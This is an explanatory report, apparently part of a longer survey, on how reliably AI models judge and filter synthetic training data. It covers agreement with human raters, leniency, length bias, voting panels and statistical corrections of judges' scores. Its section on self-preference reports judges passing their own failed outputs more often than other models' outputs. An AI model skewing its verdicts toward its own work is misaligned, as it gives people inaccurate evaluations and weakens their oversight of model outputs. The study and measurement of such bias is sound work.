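Gemini agreed with the clinician on hallucinations 90% of the time but missed three of the four that the clinician flagged. For factual errors, its kappa implies that it flagged 12 items, including 9 that the clinician did not. Because only one clinician rated the items, it is unclear how many of those 9 were false alarms and how many were errors the clinician overlooked.

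The judges did better at finding bad items than at naming what was wrong with them. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had them score each item on five criteria, such as safety and clarity, and tried a filter that rejected any item with a negative score on any criterion. With Gemini as the judge, the filter caught 9 of the 10 items the clinician had rejected, but it also rejected 17 of the 50 the clinician had accepted (a false rejection rate of 34%). With Gemma, it caught 8 of the 10 and rejected 11 of the 50 (22%).

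The researchers later ran both judges on a sample of 200 items from each of their training sets. On the synthetic patient cases, Gemini flagged factual errors in 26% and Gemma in 8%. A developer's estimate of the error rate could therefore be about three times as high with one judge as with the other.

D3-Gym reports a much better result on an easier check. GPT-5.2 looked at the output of each task's reference program and judged whether every requested file was there and had plausible content. One of the researchers independently labelled 52 outputs, and the judge agreed on 48 of them (92%, kappa 0.85). In all four disagreements, the judge rejected an output that the researcher had accepted. Some of the faults, such as a missing file or an error message in place of results, take no scientific knowledge to spot.

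*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with human labels on 100 synthetic conversations in which an assistant uses tools to recommend tourist attractions. The judge was Mistral-7B, a small model that had to answer yes or no, without explanation, on whether the tool calls and final answer did what the user asked. The conversations are meant for testing agents, but the same check would apply to training data. The judge's kappa was 0.61 and its F1 score was 0.86, but neither figure shows whether it mostly accepted bad conversations or rejected good ones.

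In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) put database facts into sentence templates to make test items such as "A Golden Retriever is a mammal". An AI judge then kept only items that were grammatical, unambiguous, true and about well-known things. To check the judge, two annotators each labelled 50 unfiltered items of each type.

| Type of item (50 of each) | Both people accepted | Judge accepted | Judge's picks that each person confirmed |
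|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of three facts | 43 | 28 | 28 and 28 |
| One fact that implies another | 39 | 22 | 20 and 21 |
| Two categories that exclude each other | 42 | 38 | 36 and 37 |
| A fact and its negation | 31 | 23 | 22 and 22 |
| Two locations that exclude each other | 23 | 25 | 22 and 23 |

In every group, each person confirmed at least 88% of the items the judge accepted. The judge also rejected many good items. Both people accepted 39 of the items in the second row, but the judge kept only 22 in all, so it rejected at least 17 of the 39, or 44%.

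Some studies compare an AI judge with a second model instead of a human rater. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol agreed 91% of the time when given the same inputs and criteria. The paper presents this comparison as a measure of how much the choice of judge matters. It can't reveal mistakes that the two models share.

### The human ceiling

Whether a kappa of 0.70 is good depends on how well people agree with each other on the same task. Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling for the judge. Most studies that measure it have judges rate models' answers to users rather than training examples, though the two tasks are similar.

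The largest study is *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 models and three human experts compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored them as wrong, partly right or right. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.80. Of the 54 judges, 23 fell within the human range, which the researchers defined using the spread among the three pairs of experts, and 4 scored above it. The experts had been trained and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot phase of 350 tasks. Less prepared raters would probably have agreed with each other less, which would have lowered the standard for the models.

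Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested whether chatbots' replies break rules against behaviour such as flattery and pretending to be human. Six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each one, and the researchers compared these labels with verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6. They then repeated the comparison on 180 new replies, 20 for each rule. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 150 answers based on company documents, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports one for replies to users who dispute what a model has told them. The table shows the kappas from these three studies alongside those from Han and colleagues and one from the MeditronFO study, in which clinicians and a judge chose the safer of two medical answers.

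| Task | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a reference | 0.81 (best judge) | 0.80 |
| Rule-breaking in chatbot replies, 90 replies | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Rule-breaking in chatbot replies, 180 replies | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Answers from company documents | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| What happens to a disputed claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Which of two medical answers is safer | 0.31 | 0.31 |

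The judges' figures are mostly within 0.1 of the human figure, which ranges from 0.31 to 0.85. This suggests the figure depends more on the task than on whether a person or a strong model does the rating.

An AI judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is only a loose ceiling. Suppose raters label each example good or bad, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each rater 90% of the time. It would agree even more often with the raters' majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes.

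| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 82% |
| One person with the majority of three others | 88% |
| A perfect judge with one person | 90% |
| A perfect judge with the majority of three | 97% |

In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts and an AI judge labelled records of AI agents working together. On one label, the experts' kappa with each other was 0.40, while the judge's kappa with their majority vote was 0.71. The paper attributes the gap to voting, which evens out differences in how strict individual experts are. Any single expert would also look better against a majority vote, so the gap doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert. The fair test is to compare each expert with the majority of the other three, and the judge with those same majorities.

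### What separates high agreement from low

Agreement tends to be high when the judge has something definite to compare an answer with. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge used grading notes that listed the steps an agent should complete, and ruled on each step separately. Its kappa with human raters was 0.84 to 0.92, although the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure. In *EnterpriseRAG*, the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.93 on whether a model had noticed a contradiction between documents, and 0.68 on whether the model had followed its instructions strictly. The disputes about instructions concerned formatting details.

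A source text can also help indirectly, by changing the answers the judge has to rate. Bhushan and colleagues found that their judge matched human labels about 97% of the time when the answering model had retrieved passages to work from, and about 84% when it answered from memory. They point out that answers from memory were wordier and also confused human raters, who agreed with each other less on them. Part of the gap therefore comes from those answers being harder to rate.

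The need for expert knowledge is harder to overcome, as in the medical audit. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges assessed chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and their kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. Kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so the overall figures are a poor guide to agreement on any one criterion. Agreement can still be high on technical subjects. *ChemOrch* (2025), which describes synthetic training data for chemistry, reports up to 99.75% agreement between a judge and people on yes-or-no predictions of chemical properties. On open-ended chemistry answers, their scores had a correlation of 0.80, but correlation doesn't reveal whether a judge consistently scores too high.

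Fine distinctions lower agreement as well. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how well models understand new Korean words, reports 91% agreement (kappa 0.85) when a model was given only the word to define, and 72% (0.57) when it had to give the word's meaning in a particular sentence. Merging the judge's three grades into "exact" and "not exact" raised overall agreement from 81% to 89%. The grading-scale study and the *Quality Matters* validation, both described earlier, also found that agreement varied widely depending on which quality people were rating.

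AI judges struggle with some distinctions that people make easily. In *EUDAIMONIA*, human annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time on whether a reply flattered the user, but three AI judges from different companies agreed with the annotators only 65% to 70% of the time. A vague rule can't explain the lower agreement, because the annotators applied the rule consistently.

Rare errors lower kappa even when the judge's error rates stay the same, as the calculation above showed. They also leave few cases for measuring how well a judge detects errors. The clinician found four hallucinations in 60 items, so catching one more or one fewer would change a judge's detection rate by 25 percentage points.

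### Whether a larger model is a safer choice

A bigger or newer model doesn't reliably match human raters better. In Han and colleagues' test, the scores of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.818 with the experts' average, the same as GPT-4o's and slightly higher than the GPT-5 chat model's 0.809. The gap is too small to show that Qwen3-4B is the better judge, but paying for a far larger model would have brought no gain on this task. All the answers came with a reference, which probably helps small judges most.

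For *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers labelled 100 short generated texts as valid or invalid, and Qwen3.5-35B matched the human labels 80.9% of the time. The paper also reports 73.4% for GPT-5.4, but its wording suggests that this figure measures agreement with Qwen, not with people. If so, the figures don't show which model is the better judge.

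*EUDAIMONIA* gives firmer evidence about GPT-5.4, though it compares it with other large models. On the 180 replies, GPT-5.4's kappa with the annotators was 0.44, against 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 was also the strictest, reporting more violations than Claude for every chatbot tested, by 2 to 13 percentage points. Some of its disagreement with people may therefore come from its lower threshold for calling something a violation, which a change to the prompt might fix.

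All three judges nonetheless ranked the chatbots in almost the same order (rank correlations of at least 0.96). Errors on single replies largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, so a judge can be good enough for comparing models. The same judge can still be a weak filter, because filtering means deciding on each example separately, and those errors don't cancel out.

### How the comparison is run

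Measured agreement between a judge and human raters can depend on whether the raters see the judge's verdict first. In *SpecAlign* (2026), a paper on training models to follow written specifications, people read the judge's scores and marked whether they agreed. This method probably gives higher agreement than blind labelling would, because someone who has just read a plausible verdict may well accept it in a borderline case. In *The Collaboration Tax* and *KoAGE*, the human raters did not see the judge's verdict.

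*SpecAlign* also describes a separate check of its finished training data, in which two doctoral students and GPT-5.2 rated the labels. The paper reports agreement among all three raters together, which combines the agreement between the two students with the agreement between each student and the model. Separate figures would show whether the model agreed with the students less than they agreed with each other.

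Agreement also depends on the human rater. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Claude's kappa was 0.77 with one annotator and 0.43 with another on the same 30 replies. The audits for MeditronFO and the output check in D3-Gym each relied on a single person, so a different person could have produced a noticeably different result.

### What a small sample can show

The usual margin of error for a share *p* of *n* examples is

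1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 48 of 52, this formula gives 92% plus or minus 7 points, so the range reaches almost 100%. The formula is unreliable for percentages this close to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 82% to 97%. The same method gives these ranges for other results in this section.

| Result | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| D3-Gym: judge and person agree | 48 of 52 | 82% to 97% |
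| D3-Gym: judge accepts a bad output | 0 of about 21 | 0% to 15% |
| MeditronFO: judge finds a factual error | 3 of 6 | 19% to 81% |
| MeditronFO: judge finds a hallucination | 1 of 4 | 5% to 70% |
| Template facts: person confirms the judge's pick (lowest group) | 22 of 25 | 70% to 96% |

In the second row, the judge accepted none of the bad outputs, but there were only about 21 of them. A judge that accepts one bad output in ten would have a fair chance of doing the same, so the perfect record should be treated with caution. The medical results don't establish whether judges find most factual errors or miss most of them, but they are good evidence that a developer shouldn't assume the judge catches nearly everything.

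The precision of a measured false acceptance rate depends on the number of bad examples in the sample. Measuring a rate of around 25% to within 10 points takes about 72 bad examples. If a tenth of the data is bad, a developer would have to label about 720 randomly chosen examples to find that many.

Counting each label separately can make a sample look larger than it is. The 180 comparisons behind Claude's first kappa in *EUDAIMONIA* come from 90 replies, each labeled by two people. When Claude misjudged a reply, it usually disagreed with both, so the uncertainty is closer to that of 90 comparisons than 180.

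Labelling extra examples that the judge rejected finds bad ones with fewer labels, and several of these studies sampled in a similar way to include enough of each verdict. The results then need reweighting. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 examples, and a developer labels 50 of those and 50 of the 9,500 that passed. The developer finds 30 bad examples among the flagged ones and 2 among those that passed. In the sample, the judge passed 2 of 32 bad examples, or 6%. But each passed example in the sample represents 190 in the dataset, and each flagged one represents only 10. The dataset therefore contains about 380 bad examples that passed and 300 that the judge caught, which makes the false acceptance rate 56%. This estimate is still shaky because it depends on only two bad examples that passed.

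### When experts disagree

If two experts label an example differently, the judge has to disagree with one of them. Both the judge's mistakes and the experts' disagreements with each other therefore lower the overall kappa.

An AI judge can agree with a human rater about as well as two raters agree with each other and still miss many of the labels that both raters share. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, one label sorted replies into four categories by what the model did with its claim after a user disputed it. The judge's kappa with a human annotator was 0.52 and the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.54, which the researchers take as a sign that the distinction itself is difficult. But when both annotators chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Two people had independently agreed on those replies, so much of the difficulty there seems to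 lie with the judge. When the researchers reduced the four categories to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the shared human label 85.2% of the time.

Testing a judge only on cases where human raters were unanimous shows how well it agrees with them on the clearest cases, but not on disputed ones, which a filter also has to keep or discard. MeditronFO validated its judge of overall clinical preference on 576 pairs of answers for which every clinician had given the same verdict. The judge's kappa with the clinicians was 0.58, or 0.72 without ties.

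A judge's agreement with human raters is weak evidence of its quality when the raters barely agree with each other. In *Towards Synthesizing Normative Data for Cognitive Assessments* (2025), a judge rated how natural synthetic patients' speech sounded. Its scores correlated at 0.45 and 0.39 with those of two annotators, which the paper calls comparable to agreement between people. Even if so, a filter based on the judge's scores would keep a rather different set of examples from a filter based on either annotator's. The average of several people's ratings would be a steadier target for the judge.

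Some disputes between raters disappear once the requirement is clearer. Before the final round of generation for MeditronFO, four clinicians reviewed the prompts, one of which told the generator to avoid outdated treatments. They had that wording narrowed because a treatment that a well-equipped hospital has abandoned may still be the right one where resources are scarce. Under the original wording, two clinicians who pictured different hospitals could have labelled the same answer differently and both been right. A requirement that names the setting makes it possible for them to agree and gives the judge a definite standard. If experts still disagree, a developer can exclude the disputed examples from the judge's error rates and report how many there were.

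## Systematic errors in scores and how to correct them

A judge's random errors largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but its systematic errors skew scores in the same direction. If a judge favours long answers, the filtered dataset will contain more of them than people would have chosen, and scoring ten times as many examples won't remove the bias. Recent studies have measured leniency, a preference for length and polish, and a preference for text written by the judge itself or a related model. Developers can correct some of these errors, but each method depends on assumptions that can fail.

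### Leniency and strictness

Two verifiers for the same subject can err in opposite directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also cites a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

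| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 587 | 101 | 15% |
| Reward model | 426 | 6 | 1% |

The reward model gives a much cleaner set but throws away 274 right answers. The comparison is only approximate because the rates come from different tests. The wrong answers in the reward model's test were also artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to reject.

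Most judges lean toward accepting outputs. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones. Such a judge can still look accurate when most examples are valid, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) looks at the share of correct answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is only about 21 points for the judges in *Beyond Consensus*.

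*OSReward* (2026) tests judges on records of AI agents operating a computer. Wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one across all judges, and about two to one for the strongest. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as a success, and this mistake made up two-thirds of all errors. This fits Zhang's finding, described earlier, that judges overlook omissions unless the prompt makes them list what a full answer needs. The paper suggests telling the judge to verify completion explicitly, but leaves testing this to future work. A few judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, were strict rather than lenient.

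Leniency also varies between judges that are about equally accurate. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, some judges erred in only one direction on near-unanimous questions. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were all wrongful acceptances, while those of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b were all wrongful rejections. A developer who switches judges may therefore get a much stricter or looser filter even if the new judge's accuracy looks the same. More reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency in the experiment.

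### Length and polish

Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. One way to check for bias is to compare the judge's preferences with people's. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of the 12 judges they tested chose the longer response more often than the annotators did.

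Another way is to compare answers of different lengths whose relative quality is known. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes two such tests. One lengthens an answer mostly with filler, which a good judge should not count as an improvement. The other cuts an answer short, and a good judge should prefer the complete version. A Claude model slightly disfavoured the filler (−0.12, where 0 means no preference), so the preference for length, though common, is not universal. The same model preferred the complete answer to the truncated one 96% of the time.

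Stronger judges seem less affected by length bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this bias by padding responses with a fixed, harmless string of text. The bias was 0.547 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.13 for much more accurate MiniMax models.

The effect of length can also be small in practice. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared two medical models' answers, the correlation between relative length and a judge's preference was 0.13 for one judge and 0.14 for another. Length would then account for about 2% of the variation in preference, and some of that may be because the longer answers were better.

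A bias toward polished writing is harder to isolate. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had two Llama models compare summaries of 100 news articles, some written by people and some by models. They subtracted each judge's average preference for the human summaries from its average preference for the models' summaries, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the strongest possible preference for model-written text. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 0.558 and the 70-billion-parameter judge 0.620. The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of this preference may reflect real quality. Even so, a developer who uses such a judge to filter a mixture of human-written and synthetic examples could lose far more of the human-written ones.

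*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that other superficial features can mislead even strong judges and reward models. Developers can test their own judge by padding a few dozen labelled examples with sentences that add no information and checking whether the scores rise.

### Preference for a model's own text

Developers often use the same model to write examples and to check them. If the judge often picks its own answers, that may simply be because they are better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by looking only at requirements that an output has failed according to a program. They then calculate, for each judge,

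self-preference ratio = false acceptance rate on its own outputs ÷ average false acceptance rate on unrelated models' outputs

If a judge passes 30% of its own failed outputs and 20% of those from unrelated models, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient toward both has a ratio of 1.

On instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. The evidence was stronger for code, where each requirement was a unit test. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio is probably this large because it passed very few of the other models' failures, which makes the denominator tiny.

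These ratios don't show that a judge recognises and favours its own work, since a model that misunderstands a problem may write the wrong code and then approve it for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses similarly capable models as a baseline to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from uncertainty about hard questions. With this baseline, measured self-preference on a mathematics benchmark fell by 98.76% on average. On MMLU, however, 7 of 11 models still significantly preferred their own answers.

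A filter can let a bad example through whichever explanation is right, but the remedy depends on the explanation. Hiding the author's name would help only if the judge relied on it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that hiding the names removed only about 8% of judges' bias toward their own answers. It measures this bias by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

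Some judges underrate their own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares responses of equal quality and reports that 8 of 20 judges favoured their own text, 9 disfavoured it and 3 were close to neutral. Judges can also favour text from other models in the same family, which Mikhailov and colleagues found in 9 of 12 such pairings of judge and generator.

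A judge's training data can change this preference. On Schaffelder and Gatt's measure, where 0 is neutral, the small Llama judge's preference for its own summaries was 0.258. It fell to −0.013 after training on human-written answers, but only to 0.193 after training on answers the same model had written. Repeatedly training a judge on its own family's text may therefore preserve the bias.

Using a judge from another family seems a sensible precaution. If a dataset comes from several generators, the developer should also measure the judge's false acceptance rate for each one.

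### Correcting scores without human labels

DS² is a method for finding and correcting a judge's scoring errors without asking people for the right scores. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* to select training examples from a pool of about 300,000, some written by people and some by models. Language models rated each example, and the researchers converted the ratings to the 0–5 scale described earlier.

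The method relies on a score transition matrix. Each row is a correct score, each column is a score the judge gives, and each cell is the probability that an example with that row's correct score gets that column's score from the judge. Here is an invented pass-or-fail version.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 90% | 10% |
| Truly bad | 40% | 60% |

A perfect judge would have 100% in the top-left and bottom-right cells. With six possible scores, the matrix has 36 cells, including one for the chance that an example deserving a 2 receives a 4.

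Normally a developer would need human labels to fill in the matrix, but DS² uses similar examples instead. For each example, it finds the two others with the closest embeddings. Pang and colleagues assume that all three deserve the same score, so any differences in their ratings must come from the judge.

Suppose 70% of a dataset is truly good and the judge behaves as in the table. The developer knows neither fact, but can count how often the judge passes an example, an example and one neighbour, and all three. Let *g* be the share of good examples, *a* the chance that a good one passes and *b* the chance that a bad one passes. If the judge's errors on the three are independent, the counts will be close to

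*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b* = 0.75

*g* × *a*² + (1 − *g*) × *b*² = 0.615

*g* × *a*³ + (1 − *g*) × *b*³ = 0.5295

There are three equations and three unknowns. Combining them gives

*a* + *b* = (0.5295 − 0.75 × 0.615) ÷ (0.615 − 0.75²) = 1.3

*a* × *b* = 1.3 × 0.75 − 0.615 = 0.36

The two pass rates are therefore 0.9 and 0.4. The equations don't determine which rate belongs to the good examples, so the developer has to assume that the judge passes good examples more often than bad ones. The first equation then gives *g* = 0.7. DS² does the same for six scores, using the frequencies of all possible patterns.

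The matrix also gives the number of scores to correct. For each score, the rule is

number to correct = examples with that score × (1 − chance that an example deserving the score gets it × share deserving it ÷ share given it)

If the invented dataset has 10,000 examples, the judge passes 7,500 and fails 2,500.

- Wrong passes: 7,500 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ 0.75) = 1,200
- Wrong fails: 2,500 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.25) = 700

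The rule doesn't identify the 1,200 examples, so DS² ranks all the passed examples by how well their scores match their neighbours' scores, and gives the worst-matching ones the score their neighbours suggest. On the real scale, this could pull many high scores down toward 3, the most common score, so Pang and colleagues limited such changes. They then selected the examples with the highest corrected scores, preferring unusual ones when scores were equal.

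#### When similar examples deserve different scores

The assumption about neighbours fails when a small difference in wording decides whether an example is correct. If the judge correctly failed the library answer with 21 days and passed two neighbouring versions with 7 days, DS² could change the fail to a pass.

The method also fails if the judge repeats an error across similar examples. For example, if the judge passes every answer that confuses two loan periods, three such answers would get matching scores, which would look like evidence that the answers were good. DS² can therefore correct errors that vary between neighbours, but not the judge's preference for a style that they all share.

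Pang and colleagues acknowledge that similar texts can differ in correctness, but reply that their ratings also cover rarity and informativeness, and that averages over many groups can tolerate some exceptions. The point about ratings helps little if a developer mainly wants correct answers. They also point out that neighbours' scores were closer together after the correction. For ratings by Llama-3.1-8B, the share of groups with an average gap of at most one point rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. But the method moves scores toward those of their neighbours, so this would happen even if similar texts did not deserve similar scores.

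#### What the correction added

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on different selections and averaged its results on five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings for the last three rows.

| Training examples | Average result |
|---|---|
| All 300,000 | 57.7 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 57.4 |
| 10,000 chosen with AlpaGasus's method | 58.1 |
| 10,000 chosen with DS², scores uncorrected | 60.2 |
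| 10,000 chosen with DS², scores corrected | 61.4 |

The 10,000 examples selected with DS² beat the full dataset by 3.7 points. Choosing examples that were both highly rated and unusual produced most of this gain, even without correcting the scores. Correcting them added 1.2 points, largely because the result on school mathematics rose from 62.0 to 67.5, while two of the other four results fell slightly. The correction added 1.0 points with Llama as the rater and 0.4 with Mistral. It helped in all three cases, but the gains are small enough that chance could account for some of them.

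### Panels of judges

A developer can also have several models judge each example and take a majority vote. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

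The models tended to be wrong on the same pairs. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges would be worth nine votes if they were uncorrelated and one if they were perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes (1 ÷ 0.391).

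Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would reach about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel of nine reached 72.0%, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer would need labelled examples to identify that judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

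People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, but that disagreement doesn't explain most of the correlation. On pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and it was worth 1.99 on RewardBench.

Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. Repeating one judge is usually worse than using different judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of at least 0.944 between repeated votes by the same Qwen model, so nine votes provide barely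 more information than one.

#### Majority votes and lenient judges

A majority vote can make leniency worse. Suppose each of nine judges catches 25% of bad examples and wrongly rejects 4% of good ones, close to the rates Jain and colleagues reported. If their errors were independent, different voting rules would give these results.

| An example is rejected if | Bad examples caught | Good examples lost |
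|---|---|---|
| One judge, working alone, rejects it | 25% | 4% |
| At least five of nine reject it | 5% | Almost none |
| At least two of nine reject it | 70% | 5% |
| Any of the nine rejects it | 92% | 31% |

Under a majority rule, the few judges that notice a fault are usually outvoted. Jain and colleagues therefore let a minority of judges veto an output, and report that this greatly reduced the bias. Real judges' errors are correlated, so every row would be closer to the result for one judge. Developers should therefore use labelled examples to choose how many vetoes are needed to reject an output.

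Panels of judges can also reduce self-preference, because judges from the same family as the model that wrote the example cast only some of the votes. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### What agreement between judges leaves open

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a large panel to check synthetic product data at Amazon. Each of the 12,726 examples combines a product description with a claimed attribute and a label of correct, incorrect or unknown. For instance, if the description mentions a silver finish, the claim that the product is black should be labeled "incorrect". Seven models, each with three prompts, gave 21 verdicts per example. When the majority agreed with the generator's label, the researchers accepted the example without human review, and an expert decided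 the rest.

The published totals imply these outcomes.

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Panel and generator agreed, accepted automatically | 11,310 |
| They disagreed, and the expert sided with the panel | 786 |
| They disagreed, and the expert sided with the generator | 470 |
| They disagreed, and the expert chose the third label | 160 |

Scarinci and colleagues report that the panel agreed with expert labels 95.0% of the time. That figure counts all 11,310 automatically accepted examples as agreement, although no expert labeled them. On the 1,416 examples that an expert did label, the panel was right 56% of the time. These were the disputed cases, so 56% understates the panel's accuracy on the whole dataset, and 95.0% probably overstates it.

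The researchers recognised this problem and had an expert check 400 of the automatically accepted examples. The expert overturned 12 (3.0%), none of them among the 100 that the judges had accepted unanimously. Kohli's unanimous panels were wrong much more often. The task here is probably easier, because the description often states the answer, and the generator's label also had to match. The judges' errors were still correlated, and Scarinci and colleagues estimate that the 21 verdicts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their evidence that the accepted labels are mostly right comes from the expert's 400 checks.

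The dataset in *From Procedures to Permissions* has no such check, only the 91% agreement between GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol on 100 records. A second opinion from another company's model is useful, given the risk of self-preference. Exactly one of the two models was wrong on each of the nine records where they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 4.5%. The comparison sets no upper limit on that rate, because the models may make the same mistakes. Reading a few dozen of the records on which they agreed would give a better estimate.

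### Correcting an estimated pass rate

A small set of human labels can also correct an estimate of how much of a dataset is good. Suppose a judge passes 80% of the examples. On the labelled ones, it accepted 40% of the bad examples and rejected 5% of the good ones. If *g* is the share of the dataset that is truly good, then

0.95 × *g* + 0.40 × (1 − *g*) = 0.80

which gives

*g* = (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 73%

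In general,

share truly good = (pass rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The result also shows how many bad examples remain after filtering. Of every 100 examples, the judge keeps about 69 good ones and 11 bad ones, so about 14% of the kept examples are bad, though the correction can't identify which ones.

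With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when less than 89% of the dataset is good and too low when more than 89% is good. If 95% were good, the judge would pass only 92%.

#### How many labels it takes

The corrected figure is uncertain because the judge's error rates come from a sample. With 100 good and 100 bad human-labelled examples, the 95% interval here runs from about 65% to 80%. Having the judge score more of the dataset would hardly narrow it, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the limited number of human labels.

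If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen examples and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 67% to 79%, which is slightly narrower. So for a judge this lenient, the correction offers no advantage if the developer needs only one estimate. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal error rates on good and bad examples must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat direct labelling. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, was that accurate, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

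The correction is more useful when a developer can reuse the labels. It remains valid if the share of good examples changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A new generator can change those error rates by making subtler mistakes or by being related to the judge.

An alternative, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only for an adjustment. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula as

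estimate = share good in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the whole dataset − its pass rate on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If people find 72% of the sample good, the judge passes 78% of the sample and 80% of the dataset, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 73%. This method needs a labelled sample from the same dataset, so the developer can't simply reuse old labels for a new generator.

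Jain and colleagues used a regression to model the judges' biases from a small labelled set. On feedback for 366 high-school Python programs, it reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best combination of 14 models.

#### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by the gap between the judge's pass rates for good and bad examples, so a small gap magnifies every error. With the 21-point gap from Jain and colleagues' figures, a one-point error in the measured pass rate moves the estimate by almost five points.

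Correcting scores with very few labels of one kind can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether recommended products exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of products that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

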